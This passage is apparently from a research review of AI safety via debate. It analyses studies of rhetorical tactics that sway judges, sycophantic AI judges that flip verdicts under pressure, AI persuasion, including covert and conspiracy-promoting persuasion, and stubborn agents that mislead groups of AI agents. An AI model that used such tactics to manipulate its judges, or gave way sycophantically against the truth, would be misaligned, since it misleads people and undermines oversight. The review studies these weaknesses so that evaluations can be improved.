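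The team also built panels from five different models, each with its own persona, and these showed the reverse pattern. In panels of seven, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and adopted them 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). This is the best support so far for varied juries, but the debaters argued for fixed statements and did not search for the jury's blind spots. The team also changed the models and personas together, so we don't know which change caused the difference.

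## Rhetorical tactics given to the right side and to the wrong side

In Carro's experiments, the debaters did not try to find out what sways a particular jury. A debater trained to win would have a reason to do so, and might learn that judges favour long speeches, technical language or a confident tone. This wouldn't necessarily make judges less accurate, because a debater with the right answer can use the same tactics. Experimenters therefore have to give a tactic to each side in turn to measure its effect.

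### An emphatic falsehood against a neutral truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave a rhetorical tactic only to the wrong side. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks cannot get cancer. One copy of a language model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone. A second copy defended a false answer emotionally and with complete certainty. A third copy read both answers in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Neither side could reply to the other. They repeated the experiment with five small open models and with limits from 30 to 300 words.

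They wanted a confident mistake to count for more than a hesitant one, so they gave each verdict a weight. If the judge rates its confidence at 4 out of 5, and its underlying probabilities favour one answer by 0.92 to 0.08, the weight is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Their *confidence-weighted persuasion override rate* is then

(total weight of the wrong verdicts) / (total weight of all verdicts).

Suppose a judge gets 3 of 10 questions wrong. If every verdict has the same weight, the weighted error rate is 30%. If the wrong verdicts have a weight of 0.9 and the right ones 0.5, the rate rises to 44%. Swapping the weights lowers it to 19%. The rate shows whether a judge is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. It doesn't measure overconfidence in general, because a judge that is certain of everything gets the same 30% as one that is equally unsure of everything.

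Most models had their lowest rates with answers of 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B, although Phi-4 remained quite confident when it was wrong. Most models also did worse on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on those designed to mislead them.

Agarwal and Khanna conclude that rhetorical style can sway a judge even when the answer is wrong, but in their experiment the emphatic speaker always defended the false answer and the neutral speaker always defended the true one. Suppose a judge chose the false answer 30% of the time. It might have done so just as often with two neutral speakers because it already believed the misconception, in which case the style had no effect. If it would have chosen the false answer only 10% of the time with two neutral speakers, the style added 20 percentage points. We would need debates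 between two neutral speakers to tell these cases apart, and debates with an emphatic defender of the true answer to see whether the style helps false answers more than true ones.

### The same tactic on either side

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment using short detective stories. In one story, someone steals a diamond necklace that a hostess left on her bed during a party. One AI debater accuses the real thief, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in thick carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest in a baggy suit. Both debaters have the whole story, but the judge reads only the debate. Each side describes the scene, makes its accusation and then rebuts the other side's.

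The team generated one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to include a tactic and left the rest unchanged. For each story, they wrote two versions of each of the four tactics for each side, which made 64 rewritten debates and 68 in all. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they chose the side that accused the culprit.

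| Tactic | What the rewritten speeches did | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early point as the standard for judging everything else | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty argument, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
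| Length | Added a second reason with its own supporting facts | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single tactic had a statistically significant effect, since each estimate is based on only about 75 verdicts from rewritten debates. But all four estimated effects are in the same direction, and the team's main test combines them.

### How the regression separates the tactic from the side

Call the side that speaks first A and the other B. The team set *X* to +1 if A used a tactic, −1 if B used one, and 0 if neither did. They then fitted

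log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α + β*X*,

where *P* is the probability that a judge chooses A. The term α measures how popular A is anyway, and β measures the pull of the tactic. A tactic with no effect would give a β of zero. Since every tactic went to both sides of every story, β doesn't depend on which side was right.

The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. When A uses the tactic, the right-hand side is 0.814, which gives A a 69.3% chance of being chosen. When B uses it, the right-hand side is 0.082 and A's chance is 52.0%. Moving the tactic from A to B therefore lowers A's chance by about 17 percentage points. Half of that, 8.6 points, is the average gain for a side that uses a tactic (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

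| Debate | Verdicts | Judges who chose A | Regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Tactic on A | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Tactic on B | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

In the raw percentages, side A did slightly worse with a tactic than in the plain debates, while B's share rose from 29% to 50%. The regression assumes that a tactic helps both sides equally (on the scale of log odds), so it puts A's share in the plain debates at 61%, well below the actual 71%. This gap may be chance, because the 71% comes from only 72 verdicts and could be off by more than 10 points. But the tactics may also have helped only the second speaker. The evidence that it matters which side uses the tactic is therefore stronger than the evidence that a tactic adds 8.6 points for whichever side uses it.

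Based on estimates from the published counts, judges were right about 60% of the time when the tactic supported the true accusation and about 43% of the time when it supported the false one. In the plain debates, without a tactic, they were right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The team had deliberately made the task hard by choosing as the rival an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty.

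The task's difficulty probably made the tactics look more powerful. If a judge would otherwise choose a side 90% of the time, the same β would change that figure by only about 3 percentage points, so a tactic may matter much less when one side has clearly better evidence.

### What else could have moved the judges

The length tactic added evidence as well as words. In the necklace story, the longer case against the colonel added that his suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. One judge who read it chose the colonel because the pockets gave him "a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". Liu and colleagues count this wrong verdict as following a bias, although the judge was responding to a relevant fact.

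AI judges may also be influenced more by content than by style. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares 41 techniques for writing explanations that mislead AI judges on questions about images. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained, and their ratings did not predict how badly each technique misled the judges.

A more serious problem is that the opponent in the detective debates had a turn to speak but couldn't respond to the tactic. Its speeches came unchanged from the plain debate, so it never pointed out a fallacy, translated the jargon or answered the extra reason. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether refutation protects a judge from these tactics, although Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judges even when the other side has an opportunity to respond. Refutation might not help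 much, since Arnesen and colleagues found that replies raised accuracy by at most two points in their debates.

Before showing the rewritten debates to people, the team also had six AI models judge each one. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched towards the side with the tactic and none switched away, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tactics that had already worked on an AI judge, and an ordinary attempt to use jargon or a fallacy might have a smaller effect.

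Screening also makes it harder to attribute the effect to the tactic itself. A language model writes a slightly different speech each time, and some versions are more convincing by chance. If the team had rewritten speeches without any tactic and kept those that swayed an AI judge, these might have swayed people too. The study has no such control group.

For a developer, though, the screened debates may be the relevant ones, because a debater in training also tries many speeches and keeps what wins. Speeches selected on AI judges also worked on people here, so a dishonest debater might be able to practise on cheap AI judges before facing a human one. Verdicts would become less accurate if only the wrong side used the tactics, but the effects might cancel out if both sides did, which none of the 68 debates tested.

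### Judges who noticed the tactic

After giving their verdicts, the judges said which side had seemed more biased. Of the 297 who read a rewritten debate, 88 correctly named the side that used the tactic. Of those 88, 48% had chosen that side as the winner, compared with 63% of the other judges (p = 0.014).

Noticing a tactic may have helped these judges resist it. But they answered the question after the verdict, and people may be readier to call a side biased once they have rejected it. Many judges also reported bias in the plain debates, where the team had planted none (49%, compared with 55% in the rewritten debates).

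The judges who identified the right side were about as accurate as the rest (52% versus 51%). This is unsurprising because half of the tactics supported the true accusation. A judge who distrusts every speech full of jargon will reject some truths as well as some lies. Judges who said they were familiar with the tactic in their debate followed it as often as those who weren't.

### Judges who cited physical evidence

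The researchers also sorted 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for the others (86 of 186). Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards certain kinds of evidence might help them.

But nearly all the judges who cited physical evidence, 53 of 56, had read one of the two easiest stories. In the story about a missing quarterback, they were right less often than the other judges (63% against 76%). Their whole advantage came from the necklace story, where they were right 85% of the time and the others 25%. The heel marks in the carpet point to the thief in that story, so this may show only that judges who noticed the decisive clue got the answer. Citing physical evidence did not protect judges from the tactics, since 69% of those who cited it sided with the debater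 who used one.

### Speaking order and the four stories

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the first speaker, the opposite of what Carro and colleagues found with an AI judge. They say they balanced the order, and the true accusation did come first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, but the order never changed within a story.

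The gap could therefore come from the stories. When the true accusation came first, judges who explained their verdicts were right 72% of the time in the quarterback story and 66% in the necklace story. When it came second, they were right 51% of the time in the story about a stolen school trophy and 29% in the one about a missing briefcase. A preference for the first speaker would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the quarterback and necklace stories were easier to judge. The team could test which explanation is right by running each story in both orders.

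The 8.6-point result doesn't have this problem, because each story had every tactic on both sides. But its interval reflects only the variation between judges. With four stories, all light mysteries, we can't say how much the effect would vary on other questions. A scientific dispute, for example, might give a judge more to check.

### How far current models move people

Researchers have measured much larger effects in people who talk to an AI with no opponent present. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions with an AI model or a human persuader. The AI models moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared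 for about eight hours. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI models wrote about 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the team held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, so word limits are an obvious remedy to try. The limits also cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views shifted. This fits the result for the length tactic in the detective debates, where the longer speeches also contained an extra reason.

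Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slower method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for everyday use and gave it to 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

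One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the team added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But people who did see the arguments still changed their views far less than those who had the open conversation, perhaps because the covert mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open chat.

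The open conversation is the better comparison for a debate, because a judge has to read the arguments and decide straight away. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, participants retained only about a seventh of the AI's effect five to ten months later, but that fading would not help a developer who had already used the verdict to reward a model. The 21 points and the 8.6 points still measure different things, because the first compares an argument with no argument, and the second compares two versions of an argument that an opponent also disputes.

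### Persuasion is not accuracy

Both studies measure how far people move towards a persuader, not whether they become more accurate. Whether a government should pay everyone a basic income has no correct answer, so the results can't show whether people move further when the persuader is right. Hackenburg and colleagues did check individual claims, and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its statements that were false.

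*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy with a quiz in which the same persuader argued for some right answers and some wrong ones. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. They got 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, the scores were 78.0% and 62.4%. People deferred more to Claude than to the human persuaders, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the two cases, they scored 69% with Claude, 70% with a human and 70% alone.

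Requiring the persuader to be accurate can change that balance. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. A standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion. The debaters in the detective stories were also told not to invent anything, and the tactics still influenced their judges.

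## A challenger who keeps disputing an AI judge's verdict

In most of the experiments so far, the judge heard the arguments before giving a final verdict. A challenger can also dispute the verdict afterwards, as in an appeal, and a stubborn challenger does so whatever the verdict is.

### Where the worry came from

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how models respond when a user asks whether they are sure. Accuracy fell by 5% to 25% after that one question, according to the summary in *Jagged Judges*. The question contains no argument, so it gives the model no new reason to think its answer is wrong.

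The usual explanation is preference training. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then reward the model for producing answers like the preferred ones. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model gets more reward for giving way than for defending a correct answer. In a 2023 paper, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to such preference data. The people rating the answers are also judges, and the model learns to exploit their preference for agreement. When a developer then uses the model as a judge, it tends to give in to challengers.

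*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) tested longer arguments. A persuader had up to ten rounds to convince GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 of each of 200 contested claims, such as that declawing a cat should be illegal. When a helper model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies, GPT-3.5 was persuaded 41% more often than with sound reasoning, and GPT-4 69% more often. The claims had no agreed answer, so the result doesn't show that fallacies made the models less accurate. The helper could also use false information, so invented facts may explain part of the difference.

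### Nine judges under pressure

The most extensive test of AI judges is *Jagged Judges*, which five researchers at Meta published in August 2026. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The judges decided whether chatbot responses were safe, whether a text was toxic, whether a person or an AI had written a text, and whether responses to political prompts hedged or refused. Each judge gave both yes-or-no verdicts and scores from 1 to 5, for a total of 14 judging tasks. A score had to change by at least two points to count as a flip.

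The team first checked how often the verdicts changed without pressure. They repeated each question ten times, then ten more times with a string of random characters added to the instructions. They also swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, the judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts.

The challenger then disputed each verdict for ten turns. Four versions each used one type of scripted challenge: mild doubt, a counterargument, a counterargument credited to an expert, or an invented consensus of three reviewers. A fifth version cycled through all four. In the last version, another AI model read the whole conversation and wrote a new argument each turn to change the judge's mind.

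| Challenge | Yes-or-no flips, turn 1 | Yes-or-no flips, turn 10 | Five-point flips, turn 1 | Five-point flips, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14% | 27% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Counterargument | 19% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Expert's counterargument | 22% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Invented consensus | 32% | 44% | 22% | 40% |
| Mixture of the four | 22% | 37% | 9% | 24% |
| AI persuader | 31% | 55% | 10% | 45% |

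By the tenth turn, expressing mild doubt had changed slightly more verdicts than giving a counterargument. This suggests that many of these changes had little to do with what the challenger said. Crediting the counterargument to an expert added only two or three points. Inventing a consensus had a much larger effect, but that challenge included three arguments as well as three supposed reviewers, so we can't tell which mattered more.

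Judges giving yes-or-no verdicts tended to flip on the first turn or not at all, while five-point scores drifted over several turns. Yes-or-no verdicts also more often became stricter, and five-point scores more often became more lenient. The team suspects that the scales cause this. The direction could also depend on the judges' first verdicts, because only a judge who starts with "safe" can flip to "unsafe".

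In the paper's headline figures, judges changed 25–71% of their verdicts under scripted pressure and 62–91% under the AI persuader. These figures are higher than most of those in the table. The 25–71% range matches the results for the invented consensus on yes-or-no tasks, but some other scripted challenges changed as few as 2% of verdicts. The 62–91% range seems to count a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded, whereas a single persuader changed about half.

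The researchers had also chosen mostly borderline cases. When they repeated one of the safety tasks with a random sample, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. The AI persuaders still changed about 70%, so they could overturn verdicts on ordinary cases too. Nobody tested human judges with the same challenges, so we don't know whether people would change their verdicts less often.

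### Which verdicts gave way

Averaged over tasks and challenges, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%, while GPT-5 kept only 42%. Stability without pressure poorly predicted stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts when the team just repeated the question (2%), but changed 44% under sustained pressure. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed the most verdicts under repetition (9%) and the fewest under pressure.

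The three steadiest judges were also the only three that reasoned before answering. The team used default settings, which left reasoning off for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Grok-4.1 kept 65% of its verdicts without reasoning, about 17 percentage points less than with it. The ranking may therefore reflect these settings as much as how each company trains its models.

How often a judge changed its verdict also depended on which model challenged it. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of the verdicts of another copy of itself but 47% of those of other companies' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, changing only 19% of the verdicts of another copy of itself. A developer who uses one model as both judge and challenger could therefore overestimate or underestimate how easily the judge is swayed.

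The best warning sign that verdicts would change was disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure. The smaller their majority on an item, the more often its verdicts changed later. The average rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for a judge's own consistency when asked again. The relationship went in the same direction for all 84 combinations of task and challenge.

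On one of the safety tasks, the invented consensus changed 37% of yes-or-no verdicts where human annotators had disagreed about the right label, compared with 27% where they had been unanimous. Some verdicts are easy to overturn because the case is unclear. The official label may also be doubtful in such cases, so a verdict that moves away from it isn't necessarily wrong.

### Were the flips worse than chance?

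Five of the six sets of material had labels for the correct answer. On these, 56% to 63% of the flips under the scripted challenges were corrupting, as were 70% of those under the AI persuader. The Meta team concludes that sycophancy outweighs accurate reassessment. But when a judge is usually right, most of the verdicts it could flip are correct, so many flips would be corrupting even if it changed its mind at random.

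Suppose a judge gives a correct yes-or-no verdict with probability *p*, and a challenge flips right and wrong verdicts at the same rate *f*. The challenge then spoils a share *pf* of all verdicts and corrects a share (1 − *p*)*f*, so the proportion of flips that are corrupting is

*pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = *p*.

When a judge's flips are unrelated to the truth, the share that turn a correct verdict into a wrong one equals the judge's initial accuracy. This is exact only for yes-or-no verdicts, because a judge using a five-point scale can start at the midpoint.

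Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right and then changes 25 of them when challenged. If the changes are random, about 20 are corrupting (right to wrong) and 5 are corrective (wrong to right), so 80% of the changes are corrupting and accuracy falls to 65%. If only 60% of the changes are corrupting, the judge reverses 15 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 75%. In this second case, the judge reverses half of its wrong verdicts but only 19% of its right ones. It can partly tell good challenges from bad ones, but the challenges still make it less accurate.

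For a less accurate judge, the same 60% can be worse than chance. If only 50 of the 100 verdicts were right at first, the judge has changed 30% of its right verdicts and 20% of its wrong ones, whereas random changes would affect both at the same rate on average. Accuracy falls whenever more than half of the flips are corrupting, but the judge has done worse than chance only if the corrupting share is higher than its starting accuracy.

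*Jagged Judges* doesn't report the judges' starting accuracies, apart from a figure of 60% in an invented example with five items. Its results therefore show that pressure lowered accuracy overall, but not that it did worse than chance. Under the scripted challenges, a typical judge would have done better than chance if it began with more than 63% right, and worse if it began with less than 56% right. Either starting accuracy is plausible on borderline cases.

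The persuader's results don't settle the question. If it changed about half of the verdicts and 70% of those changes were corrupting, then it made 35% of all verdicts wrong and corrected 15%. So the judges were initially right between 35% and 85% of the time, and the 70% threshold is well inside that range.

We can still compare the challenges, because the judges started from the same verdicts each time. The scripted challenges made about 1.5 correct verdicts wrong for each wrong one they corrected, while the persuader made about 2.3 wrong. This suggests that the persuader was better at overturning correct verdicts in particular. But it also changed more verdicts from the steadier judges, which alone could have raised the ratio if those judges were more accurate to begin with.

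The paper also overstates how general the damage was. The team tested 60 combinations of material, scale and challenge, and in three of them significantly more than half of the flips were corrective. They write that challenges lowered accuracy in the other 57, but in some of those the challenge may have had no clear effect in either direction.

### A study that reports starting accuracy

The missing numbers are available for two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) reports how these models compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers. For the 86 pairs where people's preference was known, the paper counts the preferred answer as correct.

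The judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts when they saw the same question again, and none when asked neutrally to reconsider. They changed 49% when a challenge favoured the answer they had rejected. On the labelled pairs, 68% of their initial verdicts agreed with people's, so if they had changed verdicts at random, 68% of the changes would have been from right to wrong. The actual share was 64%, because the judges gave up 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones.

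These judges did slightly better than chance, although the difference could be due to luck. They still became much less accurate. Out of every 100 verdicts, the challenges overturned about 31 right ones and corrected about 17 wrong ones, which would reduce agreement with people from 68% to about 55%.

Appeals to authority changed 74% of verdicts, more than any other kind of challenge. The expert's name had only a small effect in *Jagged Judges*, but the two studies made different comparisons. The Meta team gave the judge a counterargument both with and without the expert, while Dutta and Moharir compared appeals to authority with other kinds of challenge. Dutta and Moharir's judges were also older models, which may have been more deferential to experts.

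In another version, the challenge favoured one of the two answers regardless of the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the verdict the judge had already given. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but didn't move towards the favoured answer overall. Their verdicts matched it 51.3% of the time after a neutral request and 49.4% of the time after a challenge.

If the neutral request again changed almost nothing, these figures imply that judges abandoned about 18% of the verdicts that the challenge opposed and 21% of those that it supported. It is odd for a judge to change its mind after hearing that it was right. The judges may have treated any challenge as a sign of a mistake, paying little attention to which answer it favoured. That wouldn't explain why 49% of verdicts changed in the main experiment, so the two versions may also have differed in some other way.

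Successive challenges of different kinds could also return a verdict to the original. Of 59 verdicts, 10% differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after an appeal to authority came next, and 19% after an argument from evidence then followed. The final verdict therefore depended partly on when the challenger stopped. The judges' stated confidence did not help identify weak verdicts, because it was always at least 70 out of 100. Disagreement between the two judges was a better sign, since verdicts changed 75% of the time on pairs where they had disagreed and 43% where they had agreed.

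### Legal judges who ought to be persuadable

A court has to let the parties try to change its mind. Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge is bad if they never respond to a compelling argument, or if they always agree with the latest argument or the best advocate.

The researchers used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides. The researchers gave 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, the facts of a case and one argument for each side, with the two arguments always written by different models. Because the human judges had disagreed, the researchers couldn't count corrective and corrupting flips, so they measured how much the result depended on which models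 wrote the arguments.

If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the cases, the judge's persuadability is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*).

The score is the better advocate's win rate minus 50%, so a 75% win rate gives a score of 0.25. Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so a judge who ignored the arguments would score about zero. The more successful advocate in each pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time against the weakest.

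Judges can get similarly low scores for different reasons. In the main test, the better advocate won about 61% of cases when the judge was GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning and 59% when it was the much smaller GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. Swapping the order of the arguments reversed 17% of GPT-5.1's decisions and 58% of GPT-5 nano's. GPT-5.1 seems to have relied more on its own assessment of the case, while GPT-5 nano could hardly tell the arguments apart.

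The researchers also gave each judge an argument for only the side it had rejected when it saw just the facts. In one version, the judge read this argument as part of a new case. In the other, the conversation included the judge's earlier verdict, and a user then argued against it.

| Judge | Changed its decision, new case | Changed its decision, user disputes its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
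| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |

Both versions used arguments from the same advocate, so comparing them helps separate sycophancy from persuasion. The Claude models changed their verdicts far more often when a user was disputing a verdict they had just given. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-chat were a little less likely to change a verdict when they could see it was their own. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude results to sycophancy and think that using two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, since the judge has no single user to agree with.

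An appeal could therefore work better if a new copy of the judge read both sides' arguments without seeing the first verdict. The order of the arguments would still matter, since swapping it reversed at least 11% of decisions for every judge in the legal study. A developer could run each appeal in both orders and send it to a person if the verdicts differed.

It is also hard to say which arguments ought to persuade a judge. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Like the AI judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated its arguments lowest. There was some evidence that legal content mattered. When the researchers gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat a copy without it in all eight match-ups,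 though usually by a small margin.

### Training judges to resist and to accept

Training a model to keep its answer when someone argues against it is only a partial remedy. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it better at rejecting wrong answers but largely destroyed its ability to accept right ones. Training it only to accept persuasion generally had the opposite effect.

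The researchers therefore trained models both on cases where they should hold firm and on cases where they should give way. This balanced training gave the best overall accuracy on a balanced mixture of helpful and misleading persuasion. Training data from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also improved the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Persuadable judges do better on a balanced test than against a challenger who disputes every verdict, because half of the persuasion in a balanced test points to the right answer. If a judge is right with probability *p*, the challenger improves its accuracy only if wrong verdicts flip more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as often as right ones. That threshold is 4 for a judge who starts out 80% right and 19 for one who starts out 95% right. The judges in Dutta and Moharir's main experiment needed a ratio of about 2.1 but reached 1.2.

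The ratio would be easier to reach if people appealed mainly when they had found a real mistake, because more of the disputed verdicts would be wrong. A judge trained for appeals would therefore need practice with a realistic share of bad challenges. Testing it against a challenger who always objects would show whether it changes its verdict because of the argument or just because someone objected.

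## One stubborn member in a group of AI agents

A challenger who disputes a verdict tries to persuade one judge at a time. In a group of AI agents, a stubborn member can also reach the others indirectly, because any agent it persuades will repeat its answer to the rest. Developers already build such groups, for instance with one agent planning software, another writing it and a third reviewing it. A model from sociology predicts that a lone dissenter can win if it never changes its mind and the others do, although outnumbered members of AI juries often give in to the majority.

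### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of opinion change that extends an older one by Morris DeGroot. In DeGroot's model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Friedkin and Johnsen added a pull back towards each person's original opinion.

Suppose an agent's belief is the probability it gives to some answer. In the version that Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply to language models, its belief in the next round is

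*b*(*t* + 1) = γ*s* + (1 − γ)α*b*(*t*) + (1 − γ)(1 − α)*p*(*t*).

Here *s* is the agent's original belief, *b*(*t*) is its current belief and *p*(*t*) is a weighted average of its peers' current beliefs. The agent's stubbornness, γ, is the weight it gives to its original belief. The agent splits the remaining weight between its current belief and its peers, and α is the share that goes to its current belief. An agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 takes 20% of its next belief from its original one, 40% from its current one and 40% from its peers. An agent can trust some peers more than others, as long as the weights in *p*(*t*) add up to 1.

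A fully stubborn agent (γ = 1) never changes its belief. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), the group's beliefs eventually settle if at least one agent has some stubbornness and every agent can influence every other, directly or through others. Each final belief is then a weighted average of the original beliefs.

The equation doesn't account for which answer is true, so an agent defending a falsehood has the same influence as one defending the truth if both are equally stubborn and their peers trust them equally.

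### One agent against two, and against nine

Take three agents, one of them fixed at 1. The other two start at 0, give equal weight to the other two agents and give no weight to their own current belief (α = 0). These two always share the same belief, *x*, which stops changing when

*x* = (1 − γ)(½ + ½*x*), so *x* = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

With no stubbornness, both other agents end at 1, fully adopting the fixed agent's position. With a stubbornness of 0.2, they move to 0.40, 0.56 and 0.62 in the first three rounds and end at about 0.67. With 0.6, they end at 0.25.

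For *n* ordinary agents with stubbornness γ, the final belief is (1 − γ)/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ). Nine agents with a stubbornness of 0.2 end at about 0.31, and it would take 36 to bring that down to 0.10. If the agents have no stubbornness, the final belief is 1 however many there are, and adding agents only delays it. After ten rounds, the belief of nine such agents has reached 0.69 and is still rising.

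If we add a second, opposing fixed agent at 0 to the group of three, the two ordinary agents end at 0.5 instead, even if they have no stubbornness of their own. This resembles a debate, in which neither side can win just by refusing to change its position.

### How well the model fitted language models

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups built from six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, where they had to pick the right software tool for a request. In each of ten rounds, they exchanged arguments and gave a probability for every option. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The researchers fitted the equation's weights to the reported beliefs afterwards; the agents didn't use the equation themselves.

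They measured the fit with *R*², which is 1 when the fitted model accounts for all the variation in the data. It ranged from 0.85 for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest language model, to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. When they fitted the weights using only the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, *R*² ranged from 0.77 to 0.97.

The model also correctly predicted where a stubborn agent does the most damage. The researchers compared groups of six in which every agent heard every other with star-shaped groups, in which a hub agent exchanged messages with all the others, who heard only the hub. They used questions that all the ordinary agents got right without a stubborn agent present, and counted how often an ordinary agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The last column below shows the equation's results for the example's values, γ = 0.2 and α = 0, which aren't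 fitted to the data.

| Position of the stubborn agent | Ordinary agents misled | Average final belief in the wrong answer, by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 65% | 0.80 |
| Everyone hears everyone | 33% | 0.44 |
| Edge of a star | 24% | 0.28 |

The two columns measure different things, but the order is the same. When the stubborn agent is at the hub, the others hear only that agent, so the equation gives 0.80 for any number of agents.

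The high values of *R*² are less impressive than they look, because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds and a prediction that nothing will change after the seventh round might do nearly as well. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) set a harder test in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* by predicting the changes from one round to the next. Their groups of three agents tried to diagnose diseases from symptoms. The Friedkin-Johnsen model had an average *R*² of 0.30 to 0.37 on the runs used to fit it, but only 0.04 to 0.12 on new runs.

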